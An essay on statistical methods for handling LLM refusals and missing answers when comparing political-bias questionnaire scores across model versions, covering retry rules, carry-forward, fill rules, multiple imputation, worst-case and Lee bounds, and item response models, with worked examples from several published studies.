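Exclusion can also happen when a researcher runs a questionnaire several times and averages all the valid responses. Suppose the newer version in the ten-item example answers items 1 to 4 in only two runs out of ten, always with −1, and answers the other items every time. Its 68 valid responses average +0.18. But if the researcher averages the runs for each item first and then averages the ten items, the score is −0.2, the same as the older version's. Pooling gives less weight to the items that a version often declines, even if it answers every item at least once.

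### Asking again

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most models scored left of centre on most of the tests. When a response contained no usable answer, his program asked again, up to ten times. If that failed, it left the item blank, except on three tests that don't accept blanks, where it chose an option at random. It did this for 105 of the 96,240 items.

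Invalid responses were more common than that suggests. On average, 11% of a chat model's responses were invalid. The rate was below 1% for the most compliant models but reached 33% for GPT-4 and 31% for Claude Instant, mostly because these two often said they had no political preferences. The figure of 105 counts only the random answers on the three tests that required them. It leaves out the blanks on the other eight tests, so it doesn't show how many items never got an answer.

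It's also hard to tell from GPT-4's 33% invalid response rate whether it consistently refused a few items or occasionally refused every item. Rozado divided the number of invalid responses by the number of all responses, which seems to include the repeated attempts. If GPT-4 answered 95% of the items at the first attempt and refused the other 5% ten times in a row, about a third of its responses would be invalid. The rate would be the same if it declined every item a third of the time at random, but then ten attempts would almost never leave an item unanswered.

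Retrying hides refusals very effectively. If a version answers an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Answer rate on each attempt | Chance of an answer within ten attempts |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose an older version answers each of the 62 Political Compass propositions 80% of the time and a newer one 20% of the time. After ten attempts at each proposition, the older version has answered all 62 and the newer one about 55. A reader would conclude that both versions are fairly willing to answer, although a user who asks the newer one a question once will usually get a refusal.

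In the ten-item example, a version that answers items 1 to 4 on only 20% of attempts would still complete all four 63% of the time if each item is tried up to ten times. If its ratings were unchanged, the researcher would report a full questionnaire, a score of −0.2, and no refusals.

Researchers can recover the answer rate by recording the number of attempts and dividing the number of answers by it. For example, with p = 0.2 and a limit of ten attempts, an item takes 4.46 attempts on average and yields an answer 89% of the time, and 0.89 / 4.46 is about 0.2. This works best item by item, because a single rate for the whole questionnaire would mix firm refusals with occasional ones, as Rozado's figure for GPT-4 does.

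Retrying also doesn't correct the bias that refusals introduce. Suppose that on one item a version would choose "strongly disagree" half the time and "disagree" half the time, but refuses nine times out of ten when it would have chosen "strongly disagree". It answers 55% of the time, so ten attempts will almost certainly produce an answer, but that answer will be "disagree" 91% of the time. Retrying samples only from the answers the version is willing to give, and this is harder to notice when the questionnaire has no missing answers.

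Whether retrying works also depends on the settings. Rozado ran his main study at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's responses vary. He then replicated it at 0.1, with a longer response limit and without the line that pushed the model to choose. The average invalid rate for chat models rose from 11% to 20%. He attributes the rise to dropping that line, which probably explains most of it. But a model is also more likely to repeat the same refusal ten times at a low temperature, which would also raise the rate.

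The replication hardly changed Rozado's political results, and the scores were fairly stable across the ten runs of each test. His finding that most chat models lean left on these tests therefore doesn't seem to depend much on how he handled refusals. His procedure may work less well for comparing two versions, which he didn't try to do, as he deliberately left out near-duplicates such as successive GPT-3.5 snapshots. A difference between snapshots may be much smaller than the distance between the average chat model and the political centre, so errors that hardly matter for his purpose could matter a good deal when comparing versions.

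Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found most of their guardrails easy to circumvent, except those of Google's Gemini and one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. If one version answers when asked again and its successor still refuses, the difference between their scores depends partly on how persistently the researcher retries.

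I would retry automatically only after technical failures, such as a dropped connection, an empty output or a response cut off by the length limit, and I would set the same retry limit for both versions. If a researcher also wants to retry refusals, it's better to run every item a fixed number of times, whether or not the first attempt succeeds. This gives an answer rate and a set of ratings for each item, and it treats all items the same regardless of which attempt first produces an answer.

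### Reusing the last answer

Tracking AI, a website by the television producer Maxim Lott, regularly gives well-known chatbots the Political Compass Test and charts their positions over time. When a chatbot refuses a question, the site asks it ten times. If the chatbot keeps refusing, the site scores its most recent answer to that question and marks the question as refused that day, according to Lott's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Medical researchers use the same method when patients miss an appointment, and call it last observation carried forward.

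With carry-forward, a chatbot that refuses 15 questions one week and none the next won't jump back and forth across the compass. If the refusals come from a temporary filter and the underlying model is the same, its last answer to each refused question is a sensible guess at what it would have said.

Carrying forward the last answer is much riskier when the model has changed. If a site keeps one record for a chatbot while the developer replaces the version behind it, the most recent answer may come from the previous version, so the older version is partly compared with itself. Suppose that every rating really moved by 0.5, but the newer version answers only 60% of the items. Carry-forward shows a shift of 0.3. In general, it shrinks a uniform change by the share of answers it reuses, and it shows no change if the newer version declines every item.

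Carry-forward can also date a change to the wrong release, leading anyone looking for the cause to examine the wrong update. Suppose version 1 rates an item at −1, version 2 would rate it at +1 but declines, and version 3 rates it at +1. The chart would show no change at version 2 and a jump at version 3, although versions 2 and 3 would rate the item the same.

Lott explains in *About TrackingAI* that the site labels a reused answer "Previous response used for scoring". The site also shows how many questions each chatbot refused, and it leaves reused answers out of a daily feature that compares fresh responses. A chatbot's position on the compass can still include reused answers, so someone comparing two versions should look up the individual answers and recalculate the scores from the fresh ones.

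People use these scores to compare versions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong forum post that discusses Tracking AI's methods, notes that models from the same lab don't score consistently on the Political Compass. It describes GPT-5.6 as the farthest left on both axes and the older GPT-4o as one of the most moderate. That difference may well be real, but before treating it as real I would want to know how many items each model refused and how old the answers in each score are.

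### Filling gaps with a middle, average or random value

Neutral fill gives a declined item the midpoint of the scale. On a scale centred on zero, the score then equals the answer rate times the average of the ratings given, so every refusal pulls it towards the centre. A version that averages −1.5 on a long questionnaire would score −0.9 after it started declining 40% of the items, if the remaining ratings kept the same average. It would look much more moderate even though its answers hadn't become more moderate. Neutral fill makes sense if the researcher has good reason to think a version declines because it has no leaning, but a refusal alone isn't enough to establish this.

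In the ten-item example, neutral fill instead moves the newer version past the centre to +0.2, because all the declined items were on the left and the remaining ratings lean right.

Plisiecki and colleagues also filled gaps with zeros, but they first rescaled each item so that the average across the models that answered it was 0. A zero therefore gave a model the average rating of the models that answered, which could be anywhere on the original scale. They filled 2,133 of 66,260 ratings (3.2%) this way, which seems unlikely to have affected their overall results much. But on COPE, they had no scores for 48 of the 50 models and replaced all 48 with zeros. Any two versions among those 48 would have had the same COPE score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that they cope with stress in the same way. COPE was only one of 45 questionnaires in the main analysis, so it can't account for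 the overall finding.

Filling in missing answers with the average of other models also makes a version's score depend on which models are in the study. Suppose four other models average −0.5 on items 1 to 4 of the example. The newer version then scores 0. If the researcher adds a fifth model that rates all four items +2, the average becomes 0 and the newer version's score rises to +0.2, although its own responses are the same.

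Random fill avoids choosing a particular value, but on a symmetrical scale it has the same average effect as neutral fill. A random rating between −2 and +2 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Four such ratings have a total variance of 8, so dividing their sum by ten items gives a standard deviation of √8 / 10, or 0.28. The newer version's score would therefore usually fall between about −0.1 and +0.5. Scoring the same responses twice with new random draws would typically give scores a few tenths of a point apart, which is as large as many of the changes a researcher would be looking for.

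Repeating the random fill many times and averaging the scores removes most of the noise but leaves the pull towards the centre. The base models Rozado tested often gave incoherent responses, and on most tests they scored close to the political centre, about where a simulated respondent scored when it chose every answer at random. He therefore treats these results as inconclusive. Replacing a chat model's refusals with random answers will move its score towards the same place.

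Rozado used random fill so rarely that it can't have distorted his averages much. On the other tests he left unanswered items blank, but the score then depends on how the test's own scoring program handles blanks. It may skip them or count them as zero, as the self-scoring form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire does.

### Counting refusals as an extreme position

A more unusual rule scores a refusal as the most conservative response. According to TokenFeed, a website that summarises AI news, an independent researcher applied this rule to each axis of a political compass with 98 questions on 14 policy areas, such as healthcare and immigration. The researcher ran the benchmark once with forced choice and once with the option "I prefer not to answer".

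| Model | Forced choice | With an opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | Refused 23, right-authoritarian | Opted out of all 98, the most right-authoritarian model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Refused none, left-libertarian | Opted out of 32, right-authoritarian |
| Kimi K2 | Refused 3, the most left-libertarian | Changed little, but didn't answer questions about Taiwan |

When it could opt out, GPT-5.3 declined every question, so its position comes entirely from the scoring rule and contains no information about its political views. If the rule had scored refusals as the most progressive response, GPT-5.3 would have been the most left-libertarian model instead.

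The rule could also explain the other two right-authoritarian results. On forced choice, Claude scored +0.121 on the economic axis and +0.245 on the social one, where positive numbers are progressive. I assume that both axes run from −1 to +1, that refusals fall evenly across them, and that the remaining answers keep the same average. Opting out of 32 questions would then move Claude to about −0.24 and −0.16, in the right-authoritarian quarter, without changing any of its other answers. With 23 refusals, a model with Claude's forced-choice answers would score −0.14 and −0.05. So GPT-5.3 could have answered its 75 questions much as Claude did and still have come out as right-authoritarian.

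TokenFeed calls the scoring rule aggressive in its summary but defends the idea behind it, arguing that a model that declines to endorse universal healthcare has made a political choice in practice, and that researchers who drop refusals lose that information. I agree that the refusal rate should stay in the results. But scoring refusals as conservative answers also loses information, because the reader can no longer tell a model that opposes universal healthcare from one that won't discuss it. Scoring refusals as conservative can also be arbitrary. Kimi K2 comes from a Chinese company, and its silence on Taiwan probably has more to do with Chinese censorship than with conservatism in the Western sense.

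Extreme fill is more useful when the researcher does it in both directions. In the ten-item example, scoring the four refusals as far right gives +1.0 and scoring them as far left gives −0.6, so the newer version's score lies between these two figures. Reporting only one of them as the model's position is a mistake.

### Predicting the missing ratings

Statisticians usually prefer to estimate missing answers from the information that is available. In multiple imputation, one of the methods that Dong and Peng explain, a program predicts each missing rating from the observed ones and adds some random variation to the prediction. It does this several times, producing several complete questionnaires, and the researcher calculates the score on each. If there are k of these questionnaires, the uncertainty of the final score is:

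total variance = W + (1 + 1/k) × B

W is the average variance of the score within each completed questionnaire, and B is the variance between their scores. B is large when the program can't predict the missing ratings well, so the method is supposed to show how much they affect the score, which a single random fill can't do.

This fails in the ten-item example. Both versions gave identical ratings on items 5 to 10, so a program that predicts the newer version's ratings from the older version's will copy the older ratings and fill in −1 for all four declined items every time. The score is −0.2, as with carry-forward, and B is zero, so the result looks certain. But the estimate would be wrong by 0.8 if the newer version's real answers were +1. A more complex model wouldn't help, because there are no examples of the newer version answering the kind of item it declines.

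The result also depends on which data the program uses to predict the missing ratings. If it uses only the average of the newer version's own ratings, it fills in +0.33 and gives the same score as excluding the unanswered items. Researchers who report using multiple imputation should therefore list the variables they used. Including the older version's ratings makes the two versions more likely to look alike, while leaving them out makes the score depend on which items the newer version answered.

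Forced-choice ratings from the newer version are probably the best predictor, since they at least come from the version that declined. The researcher can compare them with the ratings that version gives without being forced. If the two match on items 5 to 10, using forced ratings for items 1 to 4 is more reasonable. But the match may not carry over to the declined items, because the developer may have trained the model differently on those subjects. Forced ratings that change with the wording or order of the options are not useful here.

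### Choosing a rule for a comparison of versions

The right rule depends on what the researcher wants to measure.

| Question about the two versions | Rule I would use | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do users get by default? | No filling, with refusals as a result in their own right | The share of each rating and of each kind of non-answer |
| Did the ratings change where both versions answer? | Matched items, averaged item by item | The number of matched items and their topics |
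| Would the newer version have answered differently? | Forced-choice ratings for the declined items, if they are stable | How many ratings are filled in, and the result without them |
| Does the newer version decline more? | No filling, and a fixed number of attempts on every item | The answer rate for each item |

For most comparisons I would make the score on matched items the main result. This requires no invented ratings, and a refusal doesn't move the score by itself. But the matched items may be a small or unrepresentative part of the questionnaire. If the newer version declines every item on religion, they can't show whether its views on religion changed. Matched scores also aren't comparable with published scores. The older version in the example scores −0.2 on the whole questionnaire and +0.33 on the matched items, so only the difference between the versions is meaningful.

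I wouldn't use carry-forward for this purpose, because it assumes that nothing changed. Neutral, random and average fill are hard to justify unless the researcher has independent reason to think that the declined items would have had middling ratings. A researcher who has to use one of them, for example because a test's website rejects blanks, should report how many ratings were filled in for each version, not just the total across all models, since one version may account for most of them.

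The researcher should choose a scoring rule before seeing the scores and apply it to both versions. Keeping the raw responses and filling in missing answers as a separate, final step lets someone else apply a different rule to the same data. If two reasonable rules show a change in opposite directions, the researcher should report both results.

For the ten-item example, I would report that the two versions gave the same ratings on all six items that both answered (−1 on two of them and +1 on four), and that the newer version declined four items, all of which the older version rated −1. A reader who knows the scale can work out the score under any of the six rules from that sentence, but couldn't do so from +0.33 or −0.2 alone.

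## Bounding the missing answers and modelling refusal separately

A researcher can calculate the score for every value the missing ratings could have had and report the range, instead of choosing one value for each.

### The lowest and highest possible score

In the ten-item example, scoring all four declined items as either far left or far right put the newer version's score between −0.6 and +1.0. The older version scored −0.2, so the change lies between −0.4 and +1.2. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds, and the economist Charles Manski did much to develop them. They need no assumption about why a version declines, but here the range includes shifts to the left and to the right.

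The width of the range depends only on how much is missing and how long the scale is:

width = share of items declined × (highest rating − lowest rating)

Here the width is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If both versions decline items, the two widths add. In the two invented comparisons on the Political Compass, the older version declined 12 of 62 propositions and the newer one 18. With ratings from 0 to 3, the range for the change is 30/62 × 3, about 1.45 points wide, in both comparisons, although the versions declined different sets of items. An item that both decline counts twice, because the older version might have rated it at one end of the scale and the newer one at the other.

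Worst-case bounds are more useful when a version declines only a few items. Suppose the older version answers everything and scores O, the newer one averages m on the items it answers, and the lowest rating is L. A shift to the right is certain if:

share declined < (m − O) / (m − L)

With the averages from the example, the limit is 0.53 / 2.33, or about 23%. If a newer version averaged +0.33 on the items it answered and declined only 20% of the questionnaire, it would have moved right whatever its missing ratings were. If it declined 40%, whether it moved right would depend on the missing ratings.

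A researcher who is willing to assume something about the declined ratings can narrow the range. One option is to limit how far each rating could have moved from the older version's −1:

| Assumption about each declined rating | Newer version's score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere on the scale | −0.6 to +1.0 | −0.4 to +1.2 |
| Within two points of the older rating | −0.6 to +0.6 | −0.4 to +0.8 |
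| Within one point | −0.6 to +0.2 | −0.4 to +0.4 |
| The same as the older rating | −0.2 | 0 |

The lower limit hardly changes because −1 is already one step from the left end of the scale. The newer version can have moved right by more than 0.4 only if its hidden ratings moved by more than a point on average, even though its visible ones didn't move at all. Forced-choice ratings can narrow the range. If the newer version picked −1 or −2 on all four items under every wording and order, and the researcher trusts those ratings, the change is between −0.4 and 0.

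These bounds account only for missing answers. A version's ratings also vary from run to run, so a researcher still needs a confidence interval around each end of the range.

### Trimming the answers that have no counterpart

Another economist, David Lee, faced a related problem in a 2009 study of whether a job-training programme raised wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and the training may have helped some people find jobs. If those extra workers earned less than the others, a simple comparison of wages would make the training look less effective than it was. Lee assumed that the training put no one out of work. He then removed the extra workers from the comparison in two ways, first as if they were the lowest-paid trained workers and then as if they were the highest-paid.

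For two versions of a model, the matching assumption is that the newer version answers nothing that the older one declined. In the example, Lee's method works like this:

1. The older version answered 100% of the items and the newer one 60%, so 40% of the older version's ratings, or four of them, have no counterpart.
2. Remove the older version's four highest ratings. The six that remain are all −1, so the newer version's average of +0.33 is 1.33 higher.
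3. Remove its four lowest ratings instead. Two −1s and four +1s remain, which average +0.33, so there is no change.

The change is therefore between 0 and +1.33. The upper bound can exceed the worst-case limit of +1.2 because Lee's bounds apply only to the items that both versions answer, while the worst-case bounds apply to the whole questionnaire.

A researcher with the item-by-version table doesn't need Lee's bounds here, because the table shows which six items both versions answered. The ratings on those items are identical, so the change is exactly 0. Lee's bounds are for a researcher who has each version's list of ratings but can't match the ratings to items, and who therefore can't rule out the other end of the range. Suppose a different newer version declined items 7 to 10 and rated items 1 to 6 with four +1s and two −1s. Its list of ratings would be the same as the actual newer version's,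 but the average on the matched items would have risen from −1 to +0.33.

The table also shows that Lee's assumption is false, because in the first Political Compass comparison the newer version answered four propositions that the older one had declined.

Matched items aren't always enough, because a version may answer the same item on some runs and decline it on others. Suppose the older version answers an item in all ten runs, with "disagree" (−1) six times and "strongly disagree" (−2) four times. The newer version answers in six runs, always with "disagree". The average rises from −1.4 to −1, but this could happen without any softening if the newer version declined exactly when it would have said "strongly disagree". Lee's method puts the change on this item between 0 and +0.67.

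Free conversations are the clearest case for trimming, because a chat with one version has no exact counterpart among chats with the other. If an older version states a view on taxes in 30 of 100 chats and a newer one does so in 20, nobody can tell which 20 of the older version's 30 to compare them with.

### Splitting a change into stance and answer rate

Suppose a published study counts refusals as neutral and gives only each version's answer rate and average rating. On a scale centred on zero, the score is S = r × m, where r is the answer rate and m is the average of the ratings given. A change in S then splits exactly into two parts:

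ΔS = r̄ × Δm + m̄ × Δr

Δ is the newer version's value minus the older version's, and r̄ and m̄ are the averages of the two versions' values. r̄ × Δm looks like the effect of a changed stance, and m̄ × Δr looks like the effect of a changed answer rate.

In the example, r falls from 1 to 0.6 and m rises from −0.2 to +0.33. The stance part is 0.8 × 0.533 = 0.427, and the answer-rate part is 0.067 × (−0.4) = −0.027. They add up to the full change of 0.4. A reader would conclude that almost all of the change came from stance, although the newer version gave the same rating as the older one on every item it answered.

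The split goes wrong because m is an average over whichever items a version answered, so it moves when the selection moves. With item-level data, a researcher can use a better split, in which N is the number of items:

ΔS = (changes in rating on matched items − older ratings on dropped items + newer ratings on gained items) / N

The table applies both splits to the two newer versions described above, which gave the same list of ratings on different items.

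| | Declines items 1 to 4 | Declines items 7 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stance part, from averages | +0.427 | +0.427 |
| Answer-rate part, from averages | −0.027 | −0.027 |
| Changed ratings on matched items | 0 | +0.8 |
| Dropped items | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total change | +0.4 | +0.4 |

For the version that declines items 1 to 4, the whole change comes from dropping four left-wing ratings. The version that declines items 7 to 10 has moved far to the right, but dropping four right-wing ratings hides half of that movement. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a study publishes only averages.

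### Separating engagement from stance in conversations

Timoneda applied several of these ideas to the scripted conversations described earlier. In each conversation, the user sends seven messages that reveal a political identity, then asks a direct question ("So should abortion be legal?") and presses twice for a straight answer, whatever the system replies. Each combination of system, topic and identity had 50 conversations, and each conversation produced three replies to score.

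Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first classified each reply as taking a position, refusing, or stating one side as plain fact. A reply that said the system personally found both sides persuasive counted as taking a position, while one that listed each side's arguments without endorsing any counted as a refusal. The models then rated only the replies that weren't refusals, from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed on 93.9% of the classifications, and Timoneda left the disputed replies out of the main analysis.

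The judges saw each reply without the surrounding conversation, which made short answers hard to score. When a system was asked whether Nazism was evil and answered "Yes", one judge often gave 5 and the other 0, on a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation. Timoneda rescored these replies as 10.

The table shows the abortion results for the five systems that gave any answers. The shift is how far a system's position moves towards the user's side with each step along the five identity levels.

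| System | Refused | Shift, answers only | Shift, refusals scored as 5 | Worst-case range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.55 to 2.59 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 | −2.27 to 2.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 | −2.04 to 2.76 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 | −2.17 to 2.57 |

Scoring refusals as a neutral 5 hides most of the accommodation by systems that usually refuse. DeepSeek accommodated users more than any other system when it answered, but it appears about half as accommodating as GPT-5.5 once its refusals are scored this way.

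On climate change, scoring refusals as neutral exaggerated how much Google's Gemma 4 accommodated users' views. The model refused nearly half the time when the user was sceptical of the science, and almost never otherwise. When it did answer sceptics, it stayed close to the scientific consensus, and the shift was 0.20 per step. Scoring each refusal as 5 added low scores for sceptical users and raised the shift to 0.69.

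Timoneda's hand coding also suggests that refusals aren't always neutral. In a pilot with an earlier GPT release, Timoneda rated 555 abortion replies that the judges later classed as refusals or disagreed about. Of these, 347 got a 5, 203 got a 6 and five got a 7, averaging about 5.4. Scoring them all at the midpoint would have removed this lean. The lean may not be typical, though, because the ratings came from one coder and covered one system that never argued for restricting abortion.

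Only GPT-5.5's worst-case range excludes zero, because most of the other systems' answers are missing. Timoneda therefore added Lee's bounds for the gap between the answers to strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. For DeepSeek, the worst-case range for this gap is −6.3 to 9.5, while Lee's is 7.8 to 8.4. Lee's range is narrow because DeepSeek gave each group very uniform answers, so it makes little difference which ones the method removes.

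Lee's range for Claude is −0.4 to 4.6. Claude seldom answered users who were not strongly conservative, so the method removes 86% of its answers to strongly conservative users and leaves about seven. That is too few to tell whether Claude adapts what it says to the user, and Timoneda relies on the difference in which users Claude answered.

Lee's assumption is harder to defend here than in his study of wages. It requires that DeepSeek would answer a liberal user in every conversation where it would answer a conservative one. DeepSeek answered in 16% of conversations with conservative users and 26% of those with liberal users. If chance decided each refusal separately, about 12% of conversations would get an answer for the conservative user and a refusal for the liberal one, which the assumption rules out. Purely random refusals would not bias the comparison, because the answers would still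 be a fair sample. The narrow range is misleading if refusals are partly random and partly related to what the system would have said.

The earlier parts of the conversations give another clue to the missing answers. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but their replies to the user's opening statements had already leaned towards the user's views. By the last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. This suggests that DeepSeek would also have leaned towards the user if it had answered the questions it refused, though a sympathetic reply to a statement isn't the same as an answer to a question.

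### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, which allows a comparison with Grok 4.3 in July. GPT-5.5 alone scored both sets of replies. The table gives the average position among replies that took a position. The last two rows follow from Timoneda's figures for each group.

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly liberal | 9.24 (34 of 150 answered) | 4.41 (44 of 150) |
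| Moderately liberal | 5.05 (44) | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | None answered | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 1.90 (20) | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 0.00 (2) | 0.83 (24) |
| All users, answers only | 5.74 (100 of 750) | 3.58 (150 of 750) |
| All users, refusals scored as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Timoneda describes the change as invisible in the average once refusals count as 5, although it shrinks from 2.16 points to 0.38. Both releases refused at least 80% of the time, so most of each average consists of fives. Averaging only the answers would have shown a large move towards restricting abortion.

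Splitting the 0.38 as before, with positions measured from 5, gives −0.36 for stance and −0.02 for answer rate. But the stance part again depends on which replies the average includes. Grok 3 gave 78 of its 100 answers to liberal users, while Grok 4.3 gave 66 of its 150 answers to liberals and 74 to conservatives. If the four groups that both releases answered get equal weight, the average falls only from 4.05 to 3.47, so most of the 2.16-point drop comes from a change in whom Grok answered.

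The drop among strongly liberal users is much harder to explain that way. Most of the evidence comes from the user's second demand for a straight answer. At that point, Grok 3 answered 28 of 50 strongly liberal users, with an average of 9.18, and Grok 4.3 answered 15, with an average of 3.93. Lee's method removes 13 of Grok 3's answers. Even if all 13 were 10s, the other 15 would average about 8.5, so the drop is at least 4.5 points. This bound assumes that Grok 4.3 answered only users whom Grok 3 would also have answered, but it would take very unusual refusals to produce a gap that large.

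Timoneda concludes that Grok stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodates conservatives. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Grok 4.3 answers conservatives more often than Grok 3 did, but its answers to moderate conservatives are more favourable to legal abortion (3.58, up from 1.90). Grok 3 gave strong conservatives only two answers, too few for a comparison. Timoneda hadn't planned to compare the two versions when collecting the February data, and nobody can check the comparison with new conversations because Grok 3 is no longer available.

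Because both versions refuse so often, the worst-case bounds on the overall change run from −8.7 to about +8 on a ten-point scale, which rules out almost nothing.

### A separate model for declining

Psychologists also separate declining to answer from stance by giving each its own statistical model. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, did this with 105 statements on subjects such as taxes, abortion, guns and migration. They tested six models, which were GPT-3.5, a Llama model with one billion parameters, and a left-wing and a right-wing variant they trained of each.

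Each model replied to each statement in its own words, 105 times. A separate language model, Mistral Small, classified every reply as one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The researchers left out a middle option because research on people suggests that including one makes answers on polarising topics less valid.

| Model | Replies that avoided answering |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% |
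| Left-wing GPT-3.5 | 0.42% |
| Right-wing GPT-3.5 | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% |
| Left-wing Llama | 3.54% |
| Right-wing Llama | 12.56% |

To analyse these replies, the researchers used item response theory, which estimates traits of the respondents and properties of the items from the same data. The part that deals with declining is a two-parameter model. Each respondent has a tendency θ (theta), and each item has a location β (beta) and a discrimination α (alpha), which measures how sharply the item separates respondents with high and low θ. With z = α(θ − β), the standard formula is:

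chance of declining = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z))

A respondent whose θ equals an item's β declines it half the time. Items with a higher β are ones that fewer respondents decline. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign in the denominator, 1 − exp(z), and this version doesn't produce probabilities:

| z | Standard formula | As printed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.54 |
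| 0 | 0.50 | Division by zero |
| 1 | 0.73 | −1.58 |

The same minus sign appears in the preprint and the published paper. The researchers fitted the model with existing software, so this is probably a printing error that didn't affect their results.

The paper used a generalized partial credit model, which is designed for ordered ratings, for the replies that did answer. The model lets the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" differ in size from the step from "disagree" to "agree", and lets the steps vary between items. In the standard model, the formula gives the chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings, given that the respondent chose one of them. The paper instead describes it as the chance of reaching the next rating given at least the current one, which belongs to a different kind of model. Its formula for ratings has the same minus sign.

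### Whether the avoidance score measures bias

Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models, especially ChatGPT, are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed, because they so often avoid taking a side. This is a reasonable description of what users get by default, since a person who put these statements to GPT-3.5 in this way would rarely have seen it agree or disagree.

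But a high avoidance rate doesn't show that a model has no leaning. GPT-3.5 answered in about 820 of its 11,025 replies (7.45%), and all of those answers could in principle have leaned the same way. The paper places GPT-3.5 between its two politically trained variants on the left-right scale. That estimate is based on about eight answers per run of the questionnaire, compared with more than 100 for each variant.

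The avoidance score doesn't show political direction either. The left-wing and right-wing GPT variants both declined less than 2% of the time, so their scores are almost the same despite their opposite politics. A low score may be a useful warning that someone has retrained a model to take sides, but a developer could also lower the score by encouraging moderate opinions.

Even the warning is uncertain, because the researchers changed two things at once. They tested the trained variants with a system prompt to reflect left-wing or conservative values, but told the original models only that they were conversational assistants. The prompt alone may have made the variants more willing to answer. Testing the original models with the political prompts, and the variants without them, would separate the two effects.

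The number of respondents is a larger problem. The researchers followed a rule of thumb that the sample should be at least five times the number of items, which here means 525. They reached 630 by counting each of the 105 runs of each model as a separate respondent. Runs of the same model resemble each other, so they contain much less information than 630 different models would. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much less:

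effective number of respondents = 630 / (1 + 104 × c)

Here c is the correlation between runs of the same model. If c is 0.5, the 630 runs are equivalent to about 12 independent respondents, and if c is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 55. The formula is for averages and only roughly applies to item parameters, but for any plausible value of c, the effective sample size is far below 525.

Differences between the six models account for about 60% of the variation in whether a reply avoids answering. An item will therefore seem to discriminate well if the two original models decline it and the four trained variants answer it. The item that contributed most to the avoidance score says that the government should put economic growth before economic equality. With only six models, it's hard to tell whether its large contribution reflects the item itself or how these models were trained.

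The scoring key also needs checking before anyone reuses the questionnaire. The code in the preprint by Wachter and colleagues reverse-scores 53 items, so agreeing with them counts as left-wing. These include statements that people with higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare, and that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful. The code doesn't reverse the statement that migrants who work and pay taxes should be allowed to stay, so agreeing with it counts as right-wing.

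The researchers suggest reusing their item parameters to score a new model and comparing its θ with that of a baseline such as ChatGPT. This would work for two versions only if the items behave the same way for both. A newer version trained to discuss taxes but not abortion would break that assumption, because it would find some items easier to answer than the older version did and others harder. The researchers call their study a pilot and stress that the scores are relative to their baseline models.

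### Models that link declining to the trait

Researchers who study people have models that connect the two parts. In 2005 Rebecca Holman and Cees Glas described a way to analyse tests in which the missing answers may depend on the trait being measured. Each respondent has two tendencies, θ for the trait and ξ (xi) for willingness to answer:

- the ratings depend on θ, for example through a partial credit model
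- whether the respondent answers an item depends on ξ, through a two-parameter model
- θ and ξ have a correlation ρ (rho) across respondents, which the researcher estimates along with everything else

If ρ is zero, the pattern of gaps gives no information about the trait, and the researcher can analyse the ratings on their own. If people who skip more questions tend to have higher θ, then ρ is negative, and the model raises its estimate of θ for a respondent with many gaps. This could happen with a depression questionnaire, since more depressed people may skip more items.

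Wachter and colleagues fit the two parts separately and don't estimate ρ. They therefore treat the missing answers as uninformative about politics when computing left-right scores, which is hard to justify for models that leave most of the questionnaire unanswered. But estimating ρ wouldn't have helped much with their data. A correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and two of the three models in each family differ from the third by design.

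The joint model is more realistic for a study as large as Plisiecki and colleagues', which covers 50 models, although models from one developer aren't independent either. It can't be fitted to two versions alone, since any two points lie on a straight line. A researcher comparing two versions has to estimate ρ from other models, and so assume that the link between, say, declining and leaning left is the same for this developer as for the rest. This is a more sophisticated form of average fill, and the result still depends on which models are in the study.

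The method also assumes that, once θ and ξ are known, a version's refusal of an item gives no further information about the rating it would have chosen. This assumption fails if a developer trains a model to decline exactly those items on which it would have chosen an extreme rating. The software would still produce an estimate and a margin of error, but both could be wrong. The worst-case bounds would still contain the true score.

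## Checking published claims that a newer version has shifted

People who read that a model has moved left or right usually have only the published study to go on. They often can't repeat it, because developers retire old versions, as xAI did with Grok 3. But they can check whether the study rules out the simplest alternative explanation, which is that the two versions answered different items. Five questions cover most of this:

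1. What share of the items did each version answer on the first attempt? If both rates are near 100%, as with GPT-3.5 in the study by Chen and colleagues, missing answers can't explain much. A single rate for all versions together doesn't help.
2. What did the researchers do with non-answers? They may have dropped them, asked again, filled in a number or, like Tracking AI, reused an old answer.
3. Do both scores cover the same items?
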